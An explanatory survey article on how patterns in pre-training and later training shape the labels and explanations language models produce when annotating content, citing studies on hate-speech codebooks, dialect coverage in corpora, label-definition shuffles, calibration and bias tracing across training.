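# Inherited bias in language models that label and explain content

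## What are annotation, explanation and inherited bias?

Annotation means labeling each item in a collection, such as a post, a news article or an image, with a label from a fixed set according to written instructions. Social scientists annotate text to count things in it, platforms to find content that breaks their rules, and engineers to produce training examples for a smaller program. Until a few years ago, trained coders and crowd workers did nearly all of this work. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of it. They can also write an explanation, which gives reasons in free text why a label fits. These models learned from very large collections of human writing, and patterns in that writing can reappear in their labels and explanations. When such a pattern pushes the output in a consistent direction, the result is inherited bias.

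### Two stages of training

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text from a huge corpus of web pages, books, forum threads and other writing, and computes a probability for every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. After trillions of such steps, the model can produce grammatical and often factual text. It has also learned which adjectives tend to accompany which nationalities, which remarks people online tend to call racist, and how a moderator's ruling usually reads. Engineers do not write these associations into the model, and the associations are not stored in one place where an engineer could delete them.

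Later training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. In learning from human preferences, people compare two answers to the same request, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and the training reinforces those that scored well. This later training can change how readily a model calls something harmful or takes a side. Kotte (2026) therefore treats a model's output as the product of both stages of training in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, an audit of three small open models as annotators. We can't tell from a skewed label alone which stage produced the skew.

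### From codebook to label

A general model can annotate content without any further training. The user writes a prompt that contains a codebook (the definitions and rules for when each label applies), the item, and a request for one of the labels. The model continues the text with a label. The prompt in *Detecting and Mitigating Hateful Content in Multimodal Memes with Vision-Language Models* (2025) is typical. It defines hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people based on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, disability or sexual orientation. It adds a rule for memes that a harmless picture with a harmless caption still counts as hateful if the two together convey a hateful message. The model must then give a short explanation, followed by the answer "hateful" or "non-hateful". Other codebooks use more specific labels. The instructions in *AHA-Memes* (2026), a collection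 of Arabic memes, divide hateful memes into subtypes with a one-line definition each. For example, "dehumanization" means portraying a group as less than human, and "exclusion" means endorsing the expulsion of a group or the denial of its rights.

Definitions like these matter because words such as "toxic" have no fixed meaning. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of the remark "you are awful at this", which may be toxic in an online game because it insults another player, but may not count under a hate-speech codebook because it attacks no protected group. A model already has some notion of toxicity from its training, and a codebook does not simply overwrite it. In the paper's tests of nine models on five datasets, better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the labels that the models had first got wrong. A narrower definition did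 lead the models to label fewer examples as toxic, so the final label depends on both what the user wrote and the notion the model already had.

### One pipeline from start to finish

Real projects often chain several models together. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) set out to train a model that labels memes and explains its labels. They started from two existing datasets, one of about 11,000 English memes labeled hateful or not hateful, and ArMeme, which has 5,725 Arabic memes labeled propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, or other. People had assigned the labels in both datasets, but models supplied most of the material added later.

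The explanations came from an earlier project, *MemeIntel*, in which Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write them. They gave the model the label that people had chosen, told it not to change the label, and asked it to explain, in at most 100 words or so, why the picture and text had led a human to choose it.

The team then added finer labels. Nobody had marked which propaganda techniques the Arabic memes used, so the team gave definitions of 23 techniques to two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama-4-Scout. Each model separately received the meme, the human label and the GPT-4o explanation in its prompt, and returned a list of techniques with short reasons. Google's Gemini-3-Pro then merged the two lists, resolved differences between them and added techniques it found missing. For the English memes, the team could use public annotations of whom each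 hateful meme attacks and how.

GPT-4.1 was again given the labels and wrote step-by-step reasoning traces for the memes. The team then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, to reproduce the labels, explanations and traces, and refined it with reinforcement learning. Part of the reward depended on how closely the model's explanation matched the wording of GPT-4o's. The finished model labelled 82.0% of the English test memes correctly. Any slant in GPT-4o's text could have affected the result in three ways, because the text was used as evidence for the technique labels, as training data and as the reference for part of the reward.

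People checked the machine-written material at three points.

| Material | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o explanations (in English) | Rated the whole English test set and 200 Arabic memes on four five-point scales | Averages of 4.01 to 4.18 for the English memes, 3.81 to 4.50 for the Arabic |
| Propaganda techniques | Two annotators labelled about 150 Arabic memes themselves | Agreement with the models of 0.77 (Gwet's AC1) |
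| Reasoning traces | Rated 200 samples from each dataset on four five-point scales | Averages of 4.63 to 4.67 for the English memes, 4.28 to 4.55 for the Arabic |

Gwet's AC1 measures agreement after discounting the matches expected by chance. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The figure of 0.77 measures how closely the techniques the models found matched those people found. This is the only one of the three checks in which people produced their own labels to compare with the models'.

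The ratings measure something narrower. For the explanations, raters saw the meme, its label and the text, and scored the text for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. Under their guidelines, they did not have to agree with the label, so a high score means that GPT-4o made a good case for a label someone else had chosen. The explanation ratings covered only test memes, while the new model learned from the explanations of 12,507 training memes.

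Kmainasi and colleagues did not compare social groups in any of these checks. They report one agreement figure for the whole sample of techniques and average the ratings over each dataset. They could easily have calculated a separate score for each category of attack in the English data, because the public annotations record whether a hateful meme attacks people over religion, race, sex, disability or nationality. Their stated limitations cover other languages, changing meme styles, animated and video memes, computing cost and the effort of collecting data, but not bias between groups. The explanations could average 4.6 whether they are equally good for every group or worse for one small group.

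### Bias as a systematic shift

Any annotator makes mistakes. Random errors have no consistent direction. A tired coder errs sometimes one way and sometimes the other, and would make different mistakes on a second pass. Bias is a systematic error that recurs in the same direction on the same kind of item, so labelling more items does not average it out.

In a clear case from the meme project, Kmainasi and colleagues followed the main training with a further round on unlabelled memes, treating the model's own majority answer as the correct one. Accuracy on the English test memes barely changed, from 82.0% to 81.8%, but more of the mistakes were now hateful memes that the model missed. It caught 64.4% of hateful memes, down from 72.9%, and recognised 92.2% of harmless ones, up from 87.5%.

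The direction can also differ from one model to the next. Kotte had three models label tweets that already had reference labels. Mistral labeled 60.4% of the non-hateful tweets as hate speech, which raised the share of hate speech in the sample to 75.2%, compared with 43.0% under the reference labels. Zephyr erred in the opposite direction on offensive language, missing 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly labeling only 3.1% of the rest as offensive. A researcher could therefore find much more or much less hostility in the same tweets depending on which of the two models they used.

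So far "bias" has described only the direction of a model's errors, not whether they are unfair. In everyday speech the word usually also implies treating some people worse than others without good reason. The two often occur together, but not always. A model that labels dry, understated praise for a kettle "neutral" when the codebook calls for "positive" has a systematic shift but treats nobody unfairly. Mistral's excess of hate-speech labels is also a systematic shift, which Kotte measured without comparing groups. Whether it is unfair too depends on facts he did not collect, such as whose tweets get the extra labels and what happens to those tweets afterwards. Labels may also be unfair without any shift from the codebook, for example when a model exactly follows a codebook for "professional" writing that marks down a regional dialect.

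Inherited bias is a systematic shift that comes from patterns in the pre-training corpus rather than from the item or the codebook. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for sorting US news into left, center and right. One prompt only defines the three labels, and another adds a list of outlets that usually belong under each. If a model given the list labels an article "left" because the article names The Atlantic, the model is following its codebook. If it does the same without the list, the association must have come from training, possibly pre-training. The drop in hateful memes caught arose in a later round of training, so it is a bias but not an inherited one.

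*Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) lists inherited bias among the limitations of its method. Small models learned to detect Russian propaganda solely from a larger model's output, so ideological or geopolitical bias from the larger model's pre-training could persist in them uncorrected.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it names the factors that actually affected the model's output. Suppose a model labels a post hateful and explains: "The phrase 'these people' treats a whole group as a nuisance." If only the username is changed, the model labels the post "not hateful", so the explanation left out a factor that affected the label.

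The explanation is plausible because the phrase is in the post and could be demeaning, but it is unfaithful because it leaves out the username, which determined the decision. A later section covers real cases of this kind that experimenters have documented. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that the way language models learn makes their explanations plausible by default, and that most evaluations measure plausibility. Faithfulness is harder to measure because researchers can't observe a model's decision directly. They rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the conclusions of these tests as varying across tasks and models.

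The term "faithfulness" adds to the difficulty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates faithfulness to the input, where the output fits the material supplied, from faithfulness to the model's own reasoning, and notes that many researchers confuse the two. The meme project's raters scored "faithfulness" in two ways. For the GPT-4o explanations, they scored how well the text reflected the logic behind the assigned label. People had chosen that label, so GPT-4o had made no decision of its own for the explanation to be faithful to in the strict sense. For the reasoning traces, they scored whether the reasoning stayed with what is visible in the meme. Kmainasi and colleagues state plainly that these scores do not assess the faithfulness of the trained model's internal reasoning, but a reader who sees only the heading "faithfulness,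 4.63" could easily assume that they do.

### Why people review explanations

People still have good reason to read what the models write, because many faults are visible in the text. An explanation may misquote a caption, invent a historical reference, repeat a slur when a description would be enough, or support "hateful" when the label is "not hateful". A careful reader with the item in front of them can catch all of these without knowing how the model works.

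In *Explain the Flag* (2026), eighteen annotators scored explanations that Claude and Llama-based models had written for texts flagged as hate speech. When the flag was wrong, content scores dropped even if the prose was fluent, because the model had to justify a mistake and brought in irrelevant or incorrect material. The annotators also said that some explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that GPT's labels and explanations might carry biases from training, read the explanations by hand, and found no harmful content in them. Such a reading can find harmful wording, but it could miss a slight preference for one kind of outlet across thousands of articles, because that preference may not show in any single explanation.

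Reading is also slow and expensive, so teams limit it. In *ProBel*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) more than quadrupled the English part of an earlier propaganda dataset. They generated the new explanations with the earlier procedure, from labels that people had already settled, but did not repeat the human ratings for the new English material, to save money. They still advise anyone who uses the resulting models in high-stakes moderation to keep trained human reviewers in the process. This safeguard depends on reviewers correcting mistakes in what they are shown, and experiments on whether they do have had mixed results.

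## How does a training corpus shape a model's labels?

When a model annotates a post, it computes a probability for each label given everything in its prompt, written P(label | codebook, text). If the codebook allows "toxic" and "not toxic", the model might give them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the software usually takes the more probable label. The training corpus affects these probabilities because it shaped the model that computes them, although it does not appear in the expression. Small shifts matter most for borderline posts. If the probability of "toxic" drops from 0.55 to 0.49, the label changes, but a drop from 0.95 to 0.89 leaves the label that a user sees unchanged.

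A corpus can skew these probabilities by at least four routes:

- **Association:** words for a group often occurred near words for violence, crime or praise.
- **Coverage:** the corpus contains little ordinary writing in some variety of a language.
- **Prior meaning:** the model has learned a meaning for the label word that differs from the codebook's.
- **Label preference:** the model favors one label word before it has seen any text to label.

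Several routes can affect the same post, and each needs its own test.

### Association

If "Arab" often appears in the same sentence as "terrorist" in the training corpus, the trained model treats "terrorist" and related words as slightly more probable when a text contains "Arab". Those related words may include labels such as "threatening", so a post that mentions "Arab" can be more likely to get that label even if it contains no threat.

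Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, measured the corpus side of this. They sampled over 3 million English documents from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many pre-training corpora draw on. They searched for 97 keywords for race, nationality, religion, disability and similar attributes, and used a classifier to discard uses that do not refer to people, such as "Asian cuisine". For each keyword *a* and each other word *w* they computed

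score(w, a) = p(w | a) ÷ average of p(w | a′) over all keywords a′ in the same class

where p(w | a) is the probability that a sentence containing *a* also contains *w*. A score of 3 means that the word accompanies this group three times as often as it accompanies groups of that class on average.

They learned little from this score alone, because the top words for "Arab" were mostly names such as "Palestinian" and "Syrian". They added a classifier that rates each sentence as positive, negative or neutral toward the group, and looked for words that were frequent near the keyword and tied to one of these ratings. The negative list for "Arab" began with "terrorist" and "assaults", while the positive list included "generosity" and "hospitality". The negative list for "black" included "fatally", "cops", "shot" and "gun". Many of the sentences with these words probably come from reports about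 people killed by police. A model could still learn to link the group with violence from sentences in which the group's members are the victims.

The associations are not always in the direction a reader would expect. Among the race and ethnicity keywords, "white" stood out for its share of negative sentences, at over 20%. Its typical words included "supremacist" and "racists".

The team also tried to weaken the associations by removing negative sentences until they made up at most 1% for every group. This cut the probability of "terrorist" near "Arab" to 46% of its earlier value, and of "supremacist" near "white" to 19%. But they did not train a model on the filtered corpus because of the cost. Their work shows that the associations exist and that developers could reduce them, but it does not show how much labels would change. The training labels for both classifiers came from another language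 model, Mixtral, whose own slant may affect the measurements.

To show that associations in the corpus affect a model's labels, a researcher would first test whether the label changes between matched texts that differ only in an identity cue. Later training could cause the same change, so the decisive experiment would train two models on corpora that differ only in the rebalanced sentences and test both on the same pairs. An easier but weaker check is whether the groups with the most negative associations in the corpus are also those whose names change labels the most.

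### Coverage

A corpus may also contain too little text in a language variety, or the wrong kind. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) examined 12 public, mostly English pre-training corpora for African American Language, a variety with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans speak. In "he be driving", for example, "be" marks a habit. The team used a classifier to estimate which US demographic group's language each document most resembled, and counted the documents for which African American Language was the most likely answer.

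Such documents made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the corpora, except for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages used as a baseline, where the share was 0.0009% (15,907 of 1.8 billion documents). RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered, had the highest share.

Even these figures are probably too high. Three native speakers with a background in linguistics read 1,054 of the texts the classifier had picked out in C4, a widely used web corpus. They found features of African American Language in 44.7% of the texts the classifier had given a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those at 0.9 or above. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The check did not cover texts the classifier had missed, so the true share remains uncertain.

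Much of the genuine-looking material was also unlike everyday speech. About 12% of the C4 documents that the classifier picked out shared long word sequences with hip-hop lyrics. The readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts with features of the variety were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written, and others came from company accounts imitating the style in advertisements. The readers also judged that 24.5% of the texts reinforced stereotypes, but they hardly agreed on which ones, so that figure deserves little weight.

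This could affect labels because a model learns what tends to accompany a way of writing. If a dialect appears in the training corpus mainly in lyrics that contain swearing, the dialect's grammar alone may make the model more likely to label a text "offensive". Deas and colleagues measured corpora, not labels, so the effect on labels is an inference.

#### What quality filters remove

Corpus builders filter the text they collect. The builders of C4 dropped every page that contained a word from a block list. Based on counts from Deas and colleagues, this removed about 37% of the documents classified as African American Language (from 447,032 to 280,604), but only about 8% of all documents (from 395 million to 365 million). It also changed the mix of grammar in the remaining text. Omitting a form of "to be", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and much less prominent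 afterwards.

Many newer filters are trained models that score a page for language, toxicity or quality. The team tested 16 automated filters on pages from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than white mainstream English. The result calls for some caution because the team chose pages to which the classifier gave a probability of at least 0.8, and in C4 readers had confirmed only 23% to 31% of such texts as African American Language. The filters may partly have been rejecting misclassified text, such as lists of rappers' names.

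A second test used better material: transcribed conversations, song lyrics and tweets. Of the 16 filters, 11 favored the conversations over the other two sources. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, since transcripts of everyday speech are rarely online.

Label errors would support the coverage route if they appeared with the dialect even when the meaning stayed the same, and if they shrank after developers added ordinary writing in that dialect to the corpus. The direction of the errors would also help, because a model trained on too little of a dialect should make mistakes both ways, whereas one trained on the dialect mainly through lyrics and parody should err mostly toward "offensive".

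### Prior meaning

A model learns a meaning for a label word during training, and that meaning may differ from the codebook's definition. *Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) illustrates this problem with the word "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, but CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes them. A model that applies its general idea of a protest would label these rallies the same way for both projects, and the labels would be wrong for at least one of them.

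Ordinary accuracy scores cannot show whether a model is following the codebook or a label's everyday meaning, because the two usually lead to the same answer. Researchers therefore create cases where they conflict. Halterman and Keith replaced label names with codes such as LABEL_1, and in another test shuffled the names so that each appeared with a different definition. Two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, did worse in both tests on reports of political violence in Pakistan. Mistral-7B also labeled a sentence supporting education funding as pro-welfare, although the codebook explicitly excluded education from that category.

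#### Swapping the definitions

In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the shuffle, giving Mistral-7B 1,000 documents from each of three datasets under ten rearrangements. If the definition of a march appears under the name "rally", a model that follows the codebook should label a march "rally", while a model that relies on the familiar meaning will still answer "march".

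| Dataset | Kept the original label | Followed the moved definition | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests (8 labels) | 55.8% | 10.8% | 33.5% |
| Political violence in Pakistan (12 labels) | 20.9% | 12.9% | 66.2% |
| Party manifestos (49 labels) | 30.3% | 3.2% | 66.5% |

On the protest data, the model followed the moved definition less often than random guessing among eight labels would (12.5%). In two datasets, most answers fitted neither scheme (last column), so the shuffle also confused the model. A larger model was not reliably better. In a smaller test on 200 documents from each dataset, Llama-3.3-70B followed the moved definition more often than Llama-3-8B on the reports from Pakistan (24.5% against 18.0%), but less often on the protest reports (24.5% against 28.0%) and never on the manifestos (0% against 7.0%). The systems tested are open models well behind the current best, and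 the test is artificial because real codebooks don't define a march as a rally.

Fine-tuning two small models on human-labeled examples made them better at reproducing the original labels but no better at following definitions. Accuracy under the normal codebook improved in all six combinations of model and dataset. Under the shuffled codebooks, the share of original labels also rose in all six, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points, while adherence to the moved definitions hardly changed or fell.

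Labeled examples in the prompt had more effect than definitions. When Mishra and colleagues changed the labels on the examples to match the moved definitions, Llama-3.3-70B's score under the new scheme rose from 0.28 to 0.60 on the protest data, where 1 is perfect. This fits the earlier finding in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) that only large models could learn reversed labels from examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports an "override rate" of zero for small models, but that rate is always zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do. The share of answers that matched the reversed labels is more useful. It was about half, roughly what guessing would produce on a two-way task.

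The evidence for hate speech is more mixed. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, shuffled the definitions of "hatespeech", "offensive" and "normal". GPT-4's agreement with the reference labels fell from 0.42 to an average of 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers take such drops as a sign that models use the definitions, but also conclude that models often fall back on what they already know. Both can be true, since GPT-4 lost only about a third of its agreement.

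#### Applying one moderation rule at a time

In September 2026, Zhang, Peng and Loftin tested a more realistic conflict in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*. They wrote three separate rules for calling a text unsafe, based on offensive wording, the author's harmful intent, and usable instructions for causing harm. A question about how to kill a person and escape punishment shows harmful intent but provides no instructions. It is therefore unsafe under the intent rule and safe under the instructions rule, but Llama-3.1-70B called it unsafe under both.

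The team ran four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, on four moderation datasets. The models did well on the datasets' original labels, which mix several criteria, with accuracies of 0.90 to 0.94 on a set of real conversations with chatbots. But where the intent and instructions rules gave different labels, the models got both labels right in only 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, and every model fell below that on the chatbot conversations, with GPT-5.2 at 17% and Gemini-2.5-Pro at 7%.

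Because these datasets had no human labels for the separate rules, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each text on six features, such as procedural detail, and converted the scores into labels with fixed thresholds. Five people checked 200 examples, and their majority vote matched the derived labels in 82% to 98% of cases, depending on the rule, so the labels are reasonable but imperfect. The results are consistent with models relying on a single broad notion of "unsafe", but the experiment did not test where that notion came from. Difficulty in judging intent could also explain some of the errors.

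#### How much a codebook can still change

Asking a model to define a label gives some indication of how accurately it will apply that label. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, the full paper behind the summary cited earlier, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models to explain in their own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar each explanation was to the definitions of six datasets. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label it more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after accounting for differences between datasets. Measures of whether a model had memorized the texts were not associated with higher accuracy. The correlation, across 54 pairs of models and datasets, does not prove that mismatched definitions caused the errors.

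In the same experiments, the share of texts that the models labeled toxic was 7 to 12 percentage points too low when they were given narrow definitions from other datasets, and 13 points too high when they were given the broadest definition. The models' stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong, so a user could not rely on it to spot a mismatched definition.

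Better codebooks can help considerably. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) asked four open models to classify what one political actor does to another. Average scores rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.633 with definitions, examples and rules for hard cases. Yet reversing the order of the codebook entries changed 21.2% of the answers in a subset of 312 examples. Scores were also low in a name-swapping test, but the researchers warn that parts of the prompt still used the old names, so the result does not isolate the effect of familiar meanings.

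In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a clearer codebook raised agreement among three human annotators from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 agreement with the humans under the same codebook, while two 7-billion-parameter models got worse. Some apparent failures to follow a codebook may therefore occur because the codebook is vague, so both people and models have to rely on their own understanding.

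A clarification that helps one model can harm another. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a clause written to stop Google's Gemma from treating jointly claimed political credit as self-promotion. Llama did not have this tendency, and it made more mistakes with the clause because it applied it too broadly.

A good test for prior meaning would compare a model's labels under two codebooks that define "toxic" differently, using texts on which the codebooks disagree. If the labels are the same under both codebooks but differ once the definitions are given neutral names such as A and B, the word "toxic" is keeping the model from applying the definitions. The test would not show which stage of training supplied the word's prior meaning. Casanova and colleagues say they cannot identify the stage either, since all their models had gone through both stages.

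### Label preference

A model can favor a label word regardless of the text it is labeling. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) reports this bias in GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI. On a dataset with equal numbers of items in 14 categories, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". It tended to predict label names more often when they were more common on the web, with a correlation of 0.67. Pre-training makes a model more likely to produce common words in general, and some of that tendency carried over into classification.

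Their remedy, called contextual calibration, measures the preference with an input that has no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string, and then removes it. The user divides each label's probability for the real text by its probability for the empty input, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

corrected P(label) = [P(label | text) ÷ P(label | empty)] ÷ sum of the same ratio over all labels

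Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| | toxic | not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Empty input | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Text to be labeled | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Text divided by empty input | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| After rescaling | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The label is "toxic" before the correction and "not toxic" afterwards. With no text, the model leaned toward "toxic", and adding the text made that label less likely.

The method assumes that an empty input should give every label the same probability. It removes bias that comes from the prompt as well as bias inherited from the corpus, because both affect the empty input in the same way. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 favored labels that appeared often among the examples in the prompt, or near its end. The correction raised accuracy, averaged over different prompts, by up to 30 percentage points.

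#### Does calibration still work with chat models?

Contextual calibration is still possible when the user can read the probabilities of the label words, as with open models that run on the user's own computers, but the benefit is much smaller than it was for GPT-3. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with only pre-training and one with instruction tuning added. On four sets of yes-or-no questions, contextual calibration improved the pre-trained version by 6.6 to 11.8 percentage points and changed the tuned version by −0.1 to +3.2 points. On four-choice exam questions, it reduced the accuracy of the pre-trained version by 9.5 to 14.0 points and of the tuned version by 0.3 to 1.7 points. They did not test toxicity labels, but the tuned models generally had weaker label preferences before calibration, which leaves less to correct.

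A different correction used the average label probabilities over about 100 items with known answers. It worked better in many cases, but only about 10% of corrections kept at least four fifths of their benefit when moved to another model or prompt format. A user would have to calibrate again after changing either.

Chat models often begin with a word such as "Sure" or "Certainly" instead of the label, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the probabilities of their first word piece match their accuracy poorly. Labels can also differ in length, as "not toxic" takes more word pieces than "toxic", and *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that length alone can favor a label. It corrects for this by adjusting the probability of the whole label for length, then dividing by the empty-input value.

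Some closed models do not provide these probabilities, so Casanova and colleagues asked their models to state a confidence from 0 to 100 instead. A user of such a model could send an empty item many times and count the answers, but a modern assistant may reply that there is nothing to label. Models that reason in writing before they answer pose another problem, because the label may already be decided in the reasoning before the model reaches the label word.

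Replacing the label words is a simpler check. If "toxic" and "not toxic" become "violates rule" and "follows rule", with the definitions unchanged, the proportion of flagged posts should stay about the same. A large change shows that the wording matters, but the cause could be either prior meaning or label preference. The empty input helps to separate the two, because label preference shows up without any text, whereas prior meaning affects particular kinds of text, such as an insult that the model labels toxic but the codebook allows.

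## Does the bias come from pre-training or from later training?

A bias is inherited if the pre-training text caused it, meaning that the same model, pre-trained on different text, would have labeled the item differently. Pre-training two large models on different corpora would be the decisive test, but few groups can afford it, so most researchers use cheaper ones. Some train an existing model on additional text, some swap the data for later training between models, and others compare saved copies of a model from different points in its training.

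### Changing the text a model learns from

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, traced political bias from corpus to label. They collected left-leaning, center and right-leaning text from news outlets and from the forum site Reddit, making six corpora of about the same size. They chose established media sources to test whether text that is not openly hateful could still cause unfair labels. They also used a classifier to filter out potentially hateful content, to avoid creating hateful models. They then continued the pre-training of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two existing models that are very small by current standards, on each corpus.

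The political compass test, a questionnaire with 62 statements, was used to measure political leaning. It gives an economic score from left to right and a social score from liberal to conservative, each between −10 and 10. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text changed it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the scores to the extremes.

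The team then trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labeled examples and settings each time, so that only the additional political text differed. All four partisan versions had an overall accuracy between 88.3% and 88.8% on one hate speech dataset, but their scores varied more by target group.

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
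|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities, and right-leaning models at detecting it against dominant groups. The results for Black and LGBTQ+ targets fit this conclusion well, but those for men do not, because one right-leaning model did best and the other did worst. When detecting misinformation, the models trained on left-leaning text were stricter about false claims from right-leaning media and more lenient about those from outlets such as CNN, while the right-leaning models did the opposite.

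This experiment shows that unlabeled text can change the labels a model later assigns, although usually by only one or two percentage points. It added the text after pre-training, so it is weaker evidence of what the original corpus contributed.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, retrained models from scratch. To reduce computation, they used a small model that learns from about 100 million words and needs just over 30 hours on a graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for a standard model of the same type. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed, which made the corpus about 59% larger. The resulting model showed less preference for stereotyped sentences. When the team instead duplicated the same number of random sentences, bias fell only slightly, so most of the improvement came from balancing the genders,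 not repetition. This is good evidence that the corpus can cause a bias, but the team measured preferences between sentences, not annotation labels, and the model was tiny.

### Swapping the instruction data

Some biases become visible only after instruction tuning. The instruction data may have introduced them, or tuning may have brought out a tendency that the model already had. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, designed an experiment called cross-tuning to separate these possibilities:

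1. They chose two pre-trained models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose tuned versions had shown opposite biases on some tests.
2. They tuned each model on its own instruction data (Tulu-2 for OLMo, Flan for T5) and, separately, on the other model's data.
3. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which affect the order of the training examples and some of the starting values.
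4. They measured 32 biases in every model and checked whether models with the same base or models with the same instruction data were more alike.

Most of these were cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors in reasoning or choice like those psychologists find in people. One example is anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences an estimate. The researchers asked a model what share of a budget to allocate, then asked again after mentioning 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers with and without the anchor, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

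They compared the groupings with a silhouette score, which also runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when each model is closer to its own group than to the other. Grouping the models by base gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. The base model therefore mattered more than the instruction data. But 0.104 is a low score, so models with the same base differed considerably from one another.

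The direction of the biases gives clearer evidence. One test measured how much a believable conclusion affects a model's judgment of a logically valid argument. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After tuning on their original data, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two models' tuning data, the scores stayed negative for most versions of OLMo and positive for most versions of T5. A researcher who had tested only the base models would have found almost no bias and might have attributed the later bias to the instruction data.

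The researchers found the same grouping by base model in versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had tuned. The main experiment had several limits. To save money, the team trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the results show the influence of the whole base model and can't isolate the effect of its corpus. Only a few of the 32 tests concerned social biases such as stereotyping, and none involved labeling content under a codebook. Cross-tuning could be used to study such labeling, with a moderation codebook and matched pairs replacing the reasoning tests.

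### When the bias appears

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied social biases directly, using more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training. The tests use pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" instead of "lazy". The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

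In OLMo 2 1B, this score rose mostly in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was also learning basic language skills. The score then stayed roughly level through the rest of pre-training and all later training. The pattern was similar in the larger OLMo 2 models, up to 13 billion parameters, and in Pythia 1B.

The team also checked whether the preferences matched associations in the corpus. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

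PMI(group, trait) = log [p(group, trait) ÷ (p(group) × p(trait))]

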